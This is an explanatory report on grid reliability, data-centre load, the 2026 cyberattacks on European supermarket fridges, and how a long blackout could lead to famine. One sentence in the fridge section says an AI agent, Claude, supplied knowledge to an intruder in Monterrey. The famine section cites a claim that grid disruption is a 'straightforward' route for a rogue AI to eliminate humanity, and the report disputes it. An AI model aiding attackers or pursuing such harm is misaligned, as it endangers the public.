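Engineers measure a grid's spare capacity by its reserve margin, which is the generating capacity left over at peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. For example, a small grid with power stations that can produce 120 megawatts (MW) and a peak demand of 100 MW has a reserve margin of 20%. If a data centre that needs 10 MW connects and nobody builds new power stations, peak demand rises to 110 MW and the margin falls to 9%. If 15 MW of power stations then broke down at peak demand, the grid would be 5 MW short, whereas without the data centre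 it would have had 5 MW to spare.

PJM runs the grid for 13 states and the District of Columbia, including Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. For the winter of 2026–27, PJM (2026) expects 182,426 MW of capacity and a peak of about 147,500 MW, which would be a winter record. That is a margin of about 24%, or 21% if planned exports count as demand. A severe storm could use up that margin. During a winter storm in December 2022, nearly a quarter of PJM's capacity failed to run when needed.

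The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability rules for the continent's grids, publishes a ten-year outlook every year. Its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) found that 13 of NERC's 23 areas may struggle to supply enough power at some point in the decade. NERC expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 gigawatts (GW) over that period, mostly because of data centres. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Three years earlier, NERC had expected ten-year growth of only 55 GW. The forecast has quadrupled in three years, which is alarming but also a reason not to put too much faith in the latest number.

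PJM, Texas, the Midwest and the Pacific Northwest all reach NERC's "high risk" category by 2029. The threshold for this category is lower than its name suggests. An area can qualify if its model shows more than 2.4 hours a year in which at least some customers lose power, and a NERC official told POWER Magazine that the criteria roughly match an old planning standard of one day of outages in ten years. The model projects about 10 such hours for PJM in 2029. The undelivered electricity would be 65.5 millionths of the year's total, or 34 minutes' worth per customer. The shortfall during those hours would average 6,800 MW, perhaps 4% of peak demand.

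These figures are averages over many simulated years, so a typical year could have no shortages and one very bad winter could have several days of them. The figures also depend on the model. NERC's table shows 310 hours for the Great Basin in 2029, but that region's modellers don't weight their results by probability as the others do, and NERC discounts the number.

The assessment mostly uses plans from July 2025 and leaves out the Midwest's fast-track power stations, which would remove the shortfall in that region's reserve margin if they open on time. In newer forecasts from PJM and Texas, some data centres open late or not at all. Texas now cuts developers' requests for power by almost half, because existing sites used much less when they first opened than they had requested. Grid Strategies' *A Preliminary Review of Seasonal Capacity Supply*, posted by the environmental group Earthjustice,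 also cites the many projects under way, though it agrees that construction delays increase the risk.

NERC's shorter-term forecasts have been less alarming. It found no high-risk region for the summer of 2026, which analysts quoted in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) called a reprieve rather than a fix. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner) reports that NERC found none for the following winter either, although it expects demand to rise in 21 of the 23 areas. Quebec, Canada's Maritime provinces and parts of the American Southeast face an "elevated" risk, meaning they could run short of electricity in extreme weather.

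### The forecast of 817 hours

In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a much more frightening forecast that Americans could face 817 hours of outages a year by 2030, compared with about 8 at the time. News headlines described this as a hundredfold increase.

The department's model assumed that data centres would add 50 GW of demand and that owners would close 104 GW of power stations that can run in any weather, mostly coal and gas. It counted only new power projects in the last stages of approval, and very few of those open after 2026, so the model has data centre demand growing for years with almost no new power stations to meet it. When the department assumed no closures, the figure fell to about 270 hours, so its warning depends heavily on the closures.

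As in NERC's assessment, an outage hour is one in which some customers have no power, though most people would still have it. The 817 outage hours add up to 34 days, but nobody forecast that a household would be without power for that long. The department's worst scenario left about 0.05% of the year's electricity undelivered, which is equivalent to around four hours without power for the average customer. That would be poor reliability by American standards.

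New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity criticised the department for leaving out how people respond to a shortage. High prices encourage companies to build more capacity, and an owner who planned to close a plant in 2028 may keep it open if electricity becomes scarce. Owners have been postponing closures, and NERC's count of planned retirements over ten years fell by about 10 GW between its last two assessments. Battery capacity available at peak times almost doubled in a year, to 31 GW.

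The department also had an incentive to produce a high estimate. President Trump had ordered the study partly to identify power stations that should stay open, and the department has used emergency powers to stop coal plants from closing. It has since told a court that such an emergency need not be imminent, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Reliability* collection. Nobody can check the forecast for 2030 yet, but it depends on closures going ahead and construction nearly stopping, and neither looks likely.

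### When data centres leave together

At about 7:55 on the morning of 22 July 2026, data centres using about 3,800 MW disconnected from the grid in Northern Virginia. The event began with a routine fault on a transmission line, which the grid's protective equipment cleared correctly. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that sensors picked up voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, described it as the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. PJM's operators had to act quickly, but they kept the grid stable.

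Marcellus Drilling News wrote in the headline of *PJM* (2026) that the data centres "nearly crashed the grid on purpose". They disconnected on purpose in the sense that their equipment is designed to do so. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, connects the event to a smaller one in July 2024, which NERC investigated. In the earlier event, a failed part on a power line made the voltage dip six times in less than 90 seconds. Many data centres have power supplies that count such dips and switch to batteries and generators after the third in a minute. About 60 sites switched at almost the same time, which removed 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. Voltage and frequency rose, operators switched off the equipment that supports the voltage, and no other customers lost power. Staff then had to reconnect many of the sites by hand, which took hours.

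The Spanish blackout showed that too much voltage can be as dangerous as too little. The eastern United States has a grid large enough to absorb the loss of 3,800 MW of demand, but Texas has a smaller grid with few connections to its neighbours. The Texas grid operator has estimated that suddenly losing more than about 2,600 MW of demand could push the frequency close to the level at which power stations start to disconnect. A repeat of the Virginia event in Texas would be well above that limit.

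This is probably the easiest way for AI's demand to cause a sudden, uncontrolled blackout, but it is also relatively easy to fix. Data centres can change their settings and equipment to stay connected through a short dip. Six days before the Virginia event, Patel (2026) reported in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had told NERC to write binding standards for data centres. NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). Until data centres have to comply, each new cluster could make the next event larger.

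### Why operators cut people off deliberately

Weather forecasts usually warn grid operators of a generation shortage days in advance. They start every power station they can, import electricity, pay factories to stop work and ask the public to use less. They can also lower the voltage by a few percent, which is called a deliberate brownout. If demand is still too high, they order rotating outages, in which local utilities disconnect some neighbourhoods for an hour or so, then reconnect them and disconnect others.

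When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage bigger, and the whole grid can collapse and have to be restarted from a complete shutdown. A rotating outage cuts off a small part of the supply to keep the rest running. Nothing has broken, so power comes back when demand drops in the evening or the weather improves.

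During a heatwave in August 2020, California's grid operator cut off about 490,000 customers one evening and 320,000 the next, none for longer than two and a half hours. South Africa had a shortage that lasted for years because its ageing coal stations kept breaking down. In 2023, the state power company cut customers off in rotation on more than 300 days. Businesses suffered badly and bought generators, but the national grid did not collapse, and the economy still grew slightly that year. Even a severe and lasting shortage therefore need not cause anything close to the 10% fall that counts as economic collapse.

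Most customers will notice higher prices first. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available, and that price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $333 for 2027–28, the highest that regulators allowed. PJM still bought 6.6 GW less than its target. FERC (2026) expected the summer's highest wholesale prices in PJM's region, New York and New England. High prices are supposed to attract new power stations, but these take years to build, and households pay more in the meantime.

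Unlike homes with electric heating, most data centres have their own generators. In the small grid described above, the shortage disappears if the 10 MW data centre runs on its generators that evening. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator make large new customers cut their use in an emergency. Partly because of this, the demand that Texas expects to be able to switch off rose from 2.7 GW to 13.3 GW for the summer of 2026. Skinner reports that operators elsewhere can ask the Department of Energy for emergency authority to order data centres onto their generators.

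### Ireland and Quebec

Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, several times the American share. The grid operator largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin and repeatedly warned of tight supply, and the government paid for emergency generators. But Ireland has not had to use rotating outages. Its regulator now lets new data centres connect if they provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand. The Irish case suggests that a government short of electricity will refuse new data centres before it allows blackouts, although Ireland is a small country and could act before the present AI boom was fully under way.

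Quebec's state utility may need to import electricity from its neighbours within three years, according to Global News' *Hydro-Québec projects deficit*. Data centres are only one of the causes. Quebec also heats most of its homes with electricity and is adding electric vehicles and new industries. Its neighbours may have little electricity to sell during a cold spell, when Quebec needs it most, because the cold usually affects them too.

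### Extreme cold

Cold weather raises electricity demand for heating while reducing supply, because gas wells, pipelines and power stations freeze. NERC found that demand can exceed forecasts by as much as 25% in the worst winter conditions, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of its assessment.

The Texas grid came close to total collapse in February 2021. So many power stations failed that operators cut 20,000 MW of demand, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. Operators couldn't rotate the outages properly because many of the lines that still had power served hospitals and other essential users. Some of the cuts hit gas facilities, which then couldn't supply the power stations. Many people were without electricity for up to four days, and the state counted 246 deaths, most from the cold. The grid's frequency stayed dangerously low for four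 minutes and 23 seconds. Had it stayed that low for nine minutes, many of the remaining power stations would have disconnected, and restarting the grid might have taken weeks.

Data centres played no real part in that. But they use roughly the same amount of power day and night, so they leave the grid with less to spare in the next such storm. *Five Winters After Uri* (Patel, 2026) reports that Winter Storm Fern took the system "very close to the edge" in early 2026. *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC has since found most generators ready for extreme cold, though its chief executive, Jim Robb, still sees "serious reliability risks" in winter. Fuel supply may matter more than the number of power stations. New England's gas pipelines are already full in cold weather, and a long freeze could use up its power stations' oil reserves.

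A power shortage like the one in Texas could kill hundreds of people without lasting two weeks, the threshold for a long blackout. For a blackout to last that long, operators would probably have to lose control of the grid and then be unable to restart it because of cold, damage or an attack. Switching data centres to their own generators would help operators keep control, but many sites store only a day or two of diesel, and lorries would have to deliver more on icy roads.

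## Could a cyberattack empty the shops?

A cyberattack could cause a food shortage without cutting the power, because supermarkets rely on software at almost every step between the factory and the till. If one of those programs stops working, food can spoil in the shop or sit in a warehouse while shelves a few miles away are bare.

### How food reaches the shelf

When a cashier scans a tin of tomatoes, the till subtracts it from the shop's stock record. Overnight, an ordering program estimates what the shop will sell next and sends an order to a regional warehouse, where another program lists the goods for workers or robots to load. Routing software assigns the lorries. The warehouse orders from manufacturers in much the same way. In the shop, small computers called controllers keep the fridges cold. Customers need a working till, and usually a card network, to pay.

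Shops could run seriously short of fresh food within about three days if lorries stopped, but shops and warehouses hold much more of everything else. The three-day figure is often applied to all food, as in the saying that a city is three days from hunger and in a warning about shop shortages from the American Trucking Associations, a lobby group. Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, reports about £2.7 billion of stock against roughly £64 billion a year in cost of sales, which is about 15 days' worth. American food retailers hold a little over 20 days' worth, judging by US Census Bureau figures. Further back in the supply chain, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the world's grain stocks equal about 30% of a year's use.

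| Stage | Rough stock |
|---|---|
| Fresh food in a shop | 1 to 3 days |
| A retailer's shops and warehouses, all goods | About 15 days (Tesco) to a little over 20 (US average) |
| American grocery wholesalers | About 20 days |
| American food manufacturers | 3 to 4 weeks |
| World grain stocks | About 110 days |

These are averages, and they include wine and washing powder as well as food. A family could eat for a while from a supermarket's stock, but would soon be eating mostly rice and tinned food.

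A shop that keeps little stock can empty quickly. Suppose it sells 1,000 litres of milk a day and keeps 2,000 in reserve. The milk will run out in two days if the lorries stop, or if they keep coming but customers buy twice as much as usual. But each delivery brings a full day's milk, so customers can buy it again the morning the lorries return. Rebuilding the reserve takes longer. If each delivery is 10% bigger than usual, it takes 20 days, so the shelves may look thin for weeks after customers can buy all the milk they need.

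All this assumes that the dairy still has milk to send, which it might not if farms and factories lost power as well.

### The attack on French fridges

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers took remote control of fridges and freezers in supermarkets across France. They started continuous defrost cycles and set the target temperature to 50°C, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026). A normal defrost briefly warms a unit to melt the ice off its cooling coils. The attack kept them heating for about six hours, according to ABC News' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026), and shops had to throw away fresh and frozen food. CBS News' *Hackers turn up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds of supermarkets* (2026) reports that the overheating also started fires.

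Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, gave an early count of about 300 affected Intermarché and Netto shops and fewer than 100 Coopérative U shops. The finance minister later put the total at about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets, or 7%. Supermarkets sell roughly two-thirds of the food French households buy, so if the affected shops were of average size, they accounted for about 5% of the country's food sales. Tins and dry goods were unaffected, so if chilled and frozen food makes up half of what these shops sell, the attack interrupted a little over 2% of the country's food sales.

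Intermarché reported losses of "tens of millions of euros" in one day, while Xinhua cites a French broadcaster's estimate of several million for the whole attack. The broadcaster's estimate looks too low, because even €5 million would be only about €7,000 for each of the 700 shops, and some shops lost their entire perishable stock. But Intermarché may want compensation, which would give it a reason to report a high figure.

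Antony Bohne, who runs an Intermarché in Paris, saved most of his fruit and vegetables because one of his suppliers received an alert at 4 a.m. His freezers had already reached nearly 40°C. By Wednesday, two days after the attack, shops were restocking, though many still had gaps on their shelves. The national cybersecurity agency had warned on Tuesday night that the attacks were "likely still underway". The finance minister said France's food supply was not at risk. The hackers had not attacked farms or factories, so a shop could sell fresh food again once its fridges were cold and a delivery had arrived.

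In the same week, the parent company of Albert Heijn, a large Dutch chain, shut down some computer systems as a precaution after what it called a "cybersecurity incident". The shutdown stopped home deliveries and disrupted supplies to shops. ABC News found empty tomato trays in a shop near The Hague, but plenty of most other things. Dutch officials saw no reason to link the incident to the French attack.

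### Default passwords

European food safety rules require shops to keep timed temperature records and to have an alarm for when a fridge gets too warm. Poireault (2026) explains in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* that many shops meet those rules by connecting their fridges to the internet, which also lets technicians fix faults remotely. The first reports of the cyberattack blamed older controllers made by the Danish firm Danfoss. But a supermarket in the Tarn region that used controllers from Dixell, a brand owned by the American firm Copeland, also lost its cooling.

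Richard Horne of the National Cyber Security Centre said the French fridges were online "with default passwords", according to Naharnet's *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). The hackers could therefore log in much as a technician would. Most of the controllers were so old that their maker, Danfoss, no longer issued security updates for them. Danfoss had told customers a year earlier that it was ending support, because continuing would bring new legal obligations to keep the products secure.

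AI probably played no part. Paul Chichester, director of operations at the British centre, said "this wasn't an AI attack". Nicole Carignan of the security firm Darktrace said there was no evidence of AI and no need for it. Darktrace sells AI-based protection, so it had a commercial reason to say the opposite. A technician near Bordeaux watched several settings change every second, which suggests an automated program, but a simple script can do that without AI.

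This is only partly reassuring, because if people can ruin the food in 700 shops without AI, attackers don't have to wait for a better model. The industrial security firm Claroty had earlier counted more than 2,700 Danfoss controllers exposed to the internet. Claroty's technology chief, Amir Preminger, told Poireault that the attack wasn't sophisticated, although the attacker had to know how to start a defrost. An AI agent could supply that knowledge, as Claude did for the intruder in Monterrey.

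A less obvious attack might do more harm. Claroty's researchers showed that a compromised Danfoss controller could switch off the cooling while still reporting normal temperatures. Staff would probably notice a fridge at 50°C, but one at 12°C might make customers ill before anyone found the fault. A separate thermometer is a cheap way to detect it. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) reports that hackers tampered with cold storage at three sites of the French blood service, where independent monitoring saved the stock.

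### The November attacks, and who was responsible

On the night of 1 November, fridges began to heat up in other countries. According to *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026), more than 50 shops in Belgium reported problems, as did several smaller ones in Sweden and over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. *European countries hit by supermarket freezer cyberattacks* (Cole, 2026) reports that thirteen of the Irish shops belonged to the SuperValu chain and that some Swedish freezers reached 55°C. DomainTools Investigations also lists Portugal, Italy, Finland, Germany and Romania, and reports attempted attacks on British meat processors.

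This new wave hit new victims but used the same method and some of the same equipment. The French agency had published a warning on 12 October naming the vulnerable controllers, and three weeks later many shops elsewhere still had them online. Repairs can be slow. A Belgian installation company told reporters that the affected units needed physical changes as well as new software. But a butcher in Athens got his fridge back within two hours, and he and his neighbours kept intruders out by switching off the Wi-Fi to their fridges.

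On 9 November, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had carried out the French attack, but he did not blame Iran for the November attacks. Prosecutors are investigating Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of the Guards that has claimed earlier attacks under the name CyberAveng3rs, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026).

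The evidence prosecutors have described is thin. They point to an attack pattern they consider typical of the unit, including the use of Farsi and internet addresses linked to devices in Iran, but another attacker could fake both the language and the addresses. Two pro-Russian groups had already claimed responsibility in a video on 4 November, though it contained nothing that the press had not reported. DomainTools Investigations considers neither explanation independently verified and calls the method "trivial", within reach of anyone who found the devices. France may have secret intelligence, and a government doesn't usually accuse another state and summon its ambassador on suspicion alone. The method also fits, because hackers using almost the same name disabled the pumps of the Irish rural water scheme in 2023, again through equipment left open to the internet. Iran is most likely responsible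 for the October attack, but this is not proven, and nobody has established who was behind the one in November.

### Earlier attacks on food companies

Most hackers who attack food companies want money. The Food and Ag-ISAC, through which American food companies share security information, counted more than 200 ransomware attacks on the industry in 2024. Shoppers noticed hardly any of them, so the famous cases are unusual.

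In May 2021, a gang called REvil attacked JBS, the world's largest meat company, which slaughters about a fifth of America's cattle. JBS stopped work at its American beef plants, and on 1 June the country slaughtered about 22% fewer cattle than a week earlier. The plants were running almost normally within days because JBS had intact backups. The company paid an $11 million ransom anyway, to stop the gang from publishing stolen data. Shops sold meat that had left the factories earlier, and few of them ran short.

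Attacks closer to the shop have caused more visible gaps on shelves. United Natural Foods, the main wholesaler for the American chain Whole Foods, found intruders in its network in June 2025 and shut its systems down. It could not process orders normally, so shelves emptied in some shops while its warehouses were full. Staff took some orders by hand, shops bought from other wholesalers, and the main systems were working again after about three weeks.

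In April 2025, criminals attacked two British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op, within about two weeks. They got in by impersonating employees. M&S kept its food halls open and went back to pen and paper to move stock, which left gaps on the shelves and increased waste. The Co-op disconnected its own systems before the criminals could encrypt them, which shortened the recovery but disrupted deliveries to more than 2,000 food shops. Islanders in western Scotland were affected most, because the Co-op was the only supermarket some of them could reach. The Co-op sent extra deliveries to its most remote shops.

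| Attack | Part of the chain | Duration | Shortages | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBS, 2021 | Meat factories | About 4 days | Few in shops | $11 million ransom |
| M&S, 2025 | Retailer | Weeks for food, 46 days for online orders | Gaps in some shops | About £300 million of profit, before insurance |
| Co-op, 2025 | Retailer | 2 to 3 weeks | Gaps in many shops, worst on islands | £206 million of lost sales |
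| United Natural Foods, 2025 | Wholesaler | About 3 weeks | Gaps at Whole Foods and other shops | $350–400 million of lost sales |
| French fridges, 2026 | Shops | Days | Fresh and frozen food at about 700 shops | Several million to tens of millions of euros |

Some of these gaps lasted long enough to count as local food shortages, but none of the attacks came close to causing a lasting national one. Other shops stayed open and the food still existed. A single company can take much longer to recover. After criminals attacked Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, in September 2025, its staff took orders by phone and fax, and drinkers bought other brands. The company expected deliveries to stay below normal until the following February.

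### What would make it worse

A country can manage without 7% of its supermarkets because the others need to sell only about 7.5% more to make up for it. If half the shops closed, the rest would have to sell twice as much. Four chains sell about two-thirds of Britain's groceries. If all four shut, the other shops would have to triple their sales, which they could not do.

An attacker could reach several chains at once through a supplier they share. In November 2024, a ransomware attack on Blue Yonder, an American maker of supply-chain software, disrupted warehouse systems at the British supermarket chain Morrisons and staff scheduling at Starbucks. The fridge attacks worked in so many countries because shops everywhere had bought the same few controllers. Without a shared supplier, the attacker has to break into each chain separately, though AI agents are making that easier. Keeping the chains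 shut for weeks would be harder, since each can fall back on paper or send every shop roughly what it sold the week before. The retailers with the most automated warehouses might struggle most, because their robots can't work from paper.

A cyberattack can also stop shops from selling the food they have. In July 2021, REvil sent ransomware through software from the American firm Kaseya, and it reached a company that ran tills for Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain. Coop closed about 800 shops, most of them for several days. Some shops let customers pay with a phone app instead. If card payments failed across a whole country, shops would have to take cash, which many people no longer carry, or trust customers to pay later. Some card terminals can store payments and send them to the bank later, and Sweden's central bank has since pressed banks and retailers to make this possible for essential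 goods.

Panic buying could turn a local problem into a national one within a day or two. In March 2020, British shoppers emptied supermarket shelves of pasta and toilet paper as the pandemic spread. The market researcher Kantar found that only about 3% of pasta buyers had taken extraordinary amounts. Most people had just added a few things or made an extra trip. The British Retail Consortium estimated that households had stored £1 billion of extra food in three weeks, or about £36 each. Supermarkets limited how much of each item customers could buy, and the government relaxed competition law so that rival chains could share information about stocks. Stocks recovered within weeks, partly because people who had stocked up stopped buying more.

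A false rumour of an attack could set off the same rush, and so could sensible advice to stock up if everyone followed it at once. The Dutch government recommends that households keep three days of supplies, and a report co-written by Pieter Zwaan of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, recommends eight, according to ABC News. If every household bought the extra five days' food in the same week, shops would need to sell about 70% more food than usual. If they spread the purchases over 20 weeks, sales would rise by less than 4%.

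## What would have to fail for millions to starve?

Starving millions of people would take months, even though a cyberattack can ruin the food in hundreds of shops in one night. The food in warehouses, silos and fields would have to run out or become unreachable, and outsiders would have to be unable or unwilling to send more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that in disasters generally, systems that depend on each other don't always fail together, and a breakdown spreads only when reserves, repair crews and emergency services fail to contain it.

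Joshua Pearce, an engineering professor at Western University in Canada, has described how a long blackout could lead to hunger. In *Eight ways to feed ourselves if rogue AI destroys modern agriculture* (Pearce, 2026), he calls long-term disruption of the grid "a straightforward approach" for an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Nothing in the record of attacks on grids suggests it would be straightforward. But his account of what happens on farms doesn't depend on who cut the power, and he has worked on the problem for more than a decade.

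### How farming fails without power

*Here are eight ways we can feed ourselves* (2026), a version of the article in the Danish magazine Økologisk Nu, gives the whole sequence. Pearce gives times for the first three steps below and for fertiliser. The other times follow from the farming year.

| What stops | When it starts to matter | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fans in chicken and pig sheds | Within hours in hot weather | Animals die |
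| Refrigeration | Days | Milk, meat and vegetables spoil |
| Fuel pumps | Days to weeks | Tractors and harvesters stop |
| Irrigation pumps | The dry part of the growing season | Harvests shrink in dry regions |
| Grain dryers | Harvest | Mould poisons stored grain |
| Fertiliser factories | The next growing season | Yields fall by 30–50% |
| Mills and slaughterhouses | When stocks of flour and meat run out | Food stays on the farm |
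| Card payments, rail signals, lorry routing | At once | National food markets break up into local ones |

Some of these steps are less deadly than they sound. Many farms have generators for their fans, and European law requires a backup where animals depend on mechanical ventilation. Even if the animals died, people would lose less food than it seems, because chickens and pigs eat far more calories than they provide as food. Most American maize and soybeans grow on rain alone. Farmers can leave maize to dry in the field or store the ears in ventilated cribs, as earlier generations did, though they lose some of the crop.

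Fuel is a harder problem. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the diesel in the world's tanks could run its farm machinery for about a year. A small generator or a hand pump can get it out of the tanks. But hospitals, waterworks and lorries would need the same diesel, so someone would have to give tractors priority at planting and harvest.

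In April 2021, Sri Lanka's government banned imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides. After two poor seasons, UN agencies reported that harvests had fallen by nearly half. Fuel shortages contributed, so the lack of fertiliser alone may explain somewhat less than that. Pearce's range of 30–50% looks reasonable. However, a blackout in one country wouldn't stop fertiliser factories elsewhere, and a fertiliser shortage takes months to reduce anyone's food.

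Pearce lists payments and transport near the end, but they probably matter most, and they would fail at the start. A country with a year's grain in its silos can go hungry if nobody can move the grain or pay for it. City water is more urgent than anything in the table, since people can survive for weeks without food but only days without water. During Venezuela's national blackout in March 2019, people in Caracas collected water from a drain that ran into a polluted river.

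### Years without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much farmers would grow if the whole world lost electricity. They divided the world's farmland into small squares and modeled statistically how yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans depend on nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for soil and climate. They then estimated yields with those inputs reduced or removed. In the first year of their scenario, farmers still have diesel and about 12% of the usual synthetic nitrogen, but no pumped irrigation. From the second year, they have only draft animals, manure and water that reaches the fields without a pump.

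In the first year, wheat yields fall by 37% and soybean yields by only 15%, partly because soybeans take nitrogen from the air. After that, yields fall by between 35% for rice and 48% for wheat and maize. Losses are largest where farming is most industrial.

| Region | Loss in year one | Loss in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | About 26% | About 26% |
| Asia | About 32% | About 32% |
| Europe and South America | About 25% | About 44% |
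| North America and Oceania | About 30% | About 48% |

Parts of central Europe could lose up to 75% of their harvests. African farmers would lose less because many use little fertiliser or machinery now, but their harvests are already smaller.

These estimates are probably too low. Moersdorf and colleagues had no usable data on seeds, and many farmers in rich countries buy new hybrid seed every year from companies that would also have stopped operating. Their method compares fields in different places, but a field in Iowa that suddenly loses its tractor differs from a field in Malawi that never had one. The model also makes the odd prediction that rice would grow better without pesticides. An earlier estimate put the overall drop at 60%.

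*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models how similar losses would affect world trade. In the model, most countries lose between a quarter and a half of their imports of staple crops. The calculation assumes that a country whose harvest falls by 30% cuts its exports by 30%. Governments would probably cut exports by much more, to feed their own people first. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, more than 20 countries restricted food exports, although world harvests had hardly changed.

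*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models a cyberattack on the American grid, including the grid's links to fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce. This scenario is closer to the 2026 warnings circulating among AI insiders and investors than a worldwide blackout lasting years, which none of them describes. If engineers restored power within a few weeks or months, Americans would eat much less, but the country could still provide enough calories for everyone if people shared the food fairly. If recovery took a year, as it might after a nuclear explosion high above the country, famine could follow.

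That puts the danger point between a few months and a year, far longer than any blackout a cyberattack has caused. Blouin and colleagues checked their model against the Venezuelan blackouts of 2019, but those lasted only days, so the model's results for longer blackouts are much less certain.

Much of this research comes from a small group around the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that David Denkenberger, a co-author of several of these papers, helped to found. Few other people have tried to calculate any of this. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the charity had to halve its budget that year, and includes an appeal for donations. The group therefore gains from showing that the danger is serious and has a solution.

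### A calorie budget

Aid agencies plan for about 2,100 kilocalories (kcal) per person per day. The world's farmers harvest roughly 2.9 billion tonnes of cereals and 420 million tonnes of soybeans a year. The following rough budget divides that harvest equally among 8.3 billion people, after subtracting the yield losses that Moersdorf and colleagues expect from the second year.

| | Kcal per person per day |
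|---|---|
| Cereals and soybeans, if people ate all of them | 3,960 |
| After a 45% fall in yields | 2,180 |
| After a further fifth goes to seed, pests and spoilage | 1,740 |
| With sugar, oils, potatoes and cassava added, after the same losses | 2,090 |

So even after a worldwide loss of industry, farmers might grow barely enough food if everyone got an equal share, which is unrealistic. The budget also leaves no grain for animals. If farmers kept feeding animals a third of the cereals and all the soybeans, people would get only about 1,400 kcal a day, including meat and milk.

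The United States has far more food to spare. If 340 million Americans lived on maize alone, they would need about 196,000 tonnes a day, or 71 million tonnes a year. A normal American harvest is around 380 million tonnes, so half a harvest would feed them for more than two years. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) calculates that stored food could feed the country for 21 to 22 months in September, when stocks are lowest, and for almost 70 months in December. That would require people to waste much less food and to eat the crops that now go to animals and fuel. People who eat almost nothing but maize can develop pellagra, a disease caused by vitamin deficiency, so they would need some of the soybean crop too.

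Richards assumes that roads, mills and power stations still work, which would not hold in a blackout. But moving the grain looks possible even in bad conditions. A heavy lorry carries about 25 tonnes, so moving 196,000 tonnes a day would take about 7,800 loads. If each round trip took four days, that would require about 31,000 lorries, around 1% of the country's heavy lorries. The government, which has done nothing like this in living memory, would have to find fuel for the lorries, tell the drivers where to go and persuade farmers to hand over grain without an electronic payment.

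Pearce would first stop feeding the same grain to animals and turning it into fuel. He estimates that the crops Americans turn into alcohol could feed 425 million people for a year, which is plausible only if he includes the ethanol they burn in cars. ALLFED is lobbying for a rule that would automatically pause American biofuel production in a global food shock. Pearce also suggests planting more beans, fishing from sailing boats and digging up lawns. These would help, but soybeans planted in June wouldn't be ready to eat until autumn.

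Other emergency foods need working factories. Richards thinks that bacteria grown on natural gas could feed every American. This would take about $530 billion in new plants, 16% of the country's gas production and 6% of its electricity. *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that meeting the whole world's protein needs this way would take 2.5 to 4.5 years. Such plants could be very useful after a volcanic winter, but they would stop in a blackout. Cole et al. (2016), in *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled*, conclude that non-industrial methods could feed everyone several times over if industry itself were lost. This is an estimate of what is physically possible, and a frightened government might manage less in its first winter.

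Keeping the grid working would be cheaper. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* puts the cost of protecting the American grid against solar storms and nuclear pulses at about $20 billion. Protection against cyberattacks would cost more.

### Would 90% of Americans die?

The best-known figure in this debate, that a year without power would kill up to 90% of Americans, comes from a novel.

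On 10 July 2008, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett told the House Armed Services Committee about a book he had read before publication. In it, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon shuts down America's infrastructure, and a year later 90% of the population is dead. High Frontier's *First Truths* (2016) identifies the book as *One Second After*, a thriller by William Forstchen in which only 25,000 people remain alive in New York City. William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on such attacks, replied that the 90% figure was in the right range. He reasoned that the country could support roughly 30 million people as a rural economy, about a tenth of its population.

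The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* describes this exchange as Graham's warning, although Bartlett had brought up the number. Pry (2014) testified to another House committee that a solar storm or a nuclear pulse could kill "9 of 10 Americans", without mentioning a novel. The number also varied. Bartlett gave 80% for a solar storm, according to Inside Defense's *Solar storms*. Former CIA director James Woolsey told senators that there were two estimates, one of them two-thirds, POWER Magazine reported.

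Graham's reasoning is the closest thing to a calculation behind the figure, and it is weak. In 1900, America had 76 million people, more than twice the number Graham thought could survive, and it still exported wheat with hardly any tractors and almost no synthetic fertiliser. In his favour, farmers in 1900 had more than 20 million horses and mules and knew how to work with them, whereas most farmers today don't. But farm output mainly limits how many people can live in the second year and after. In the first year, Americans would have the stored crops that Richards counts. For hunger to kill 90% of them within 12 months, almost none of those crops could reach the cities.

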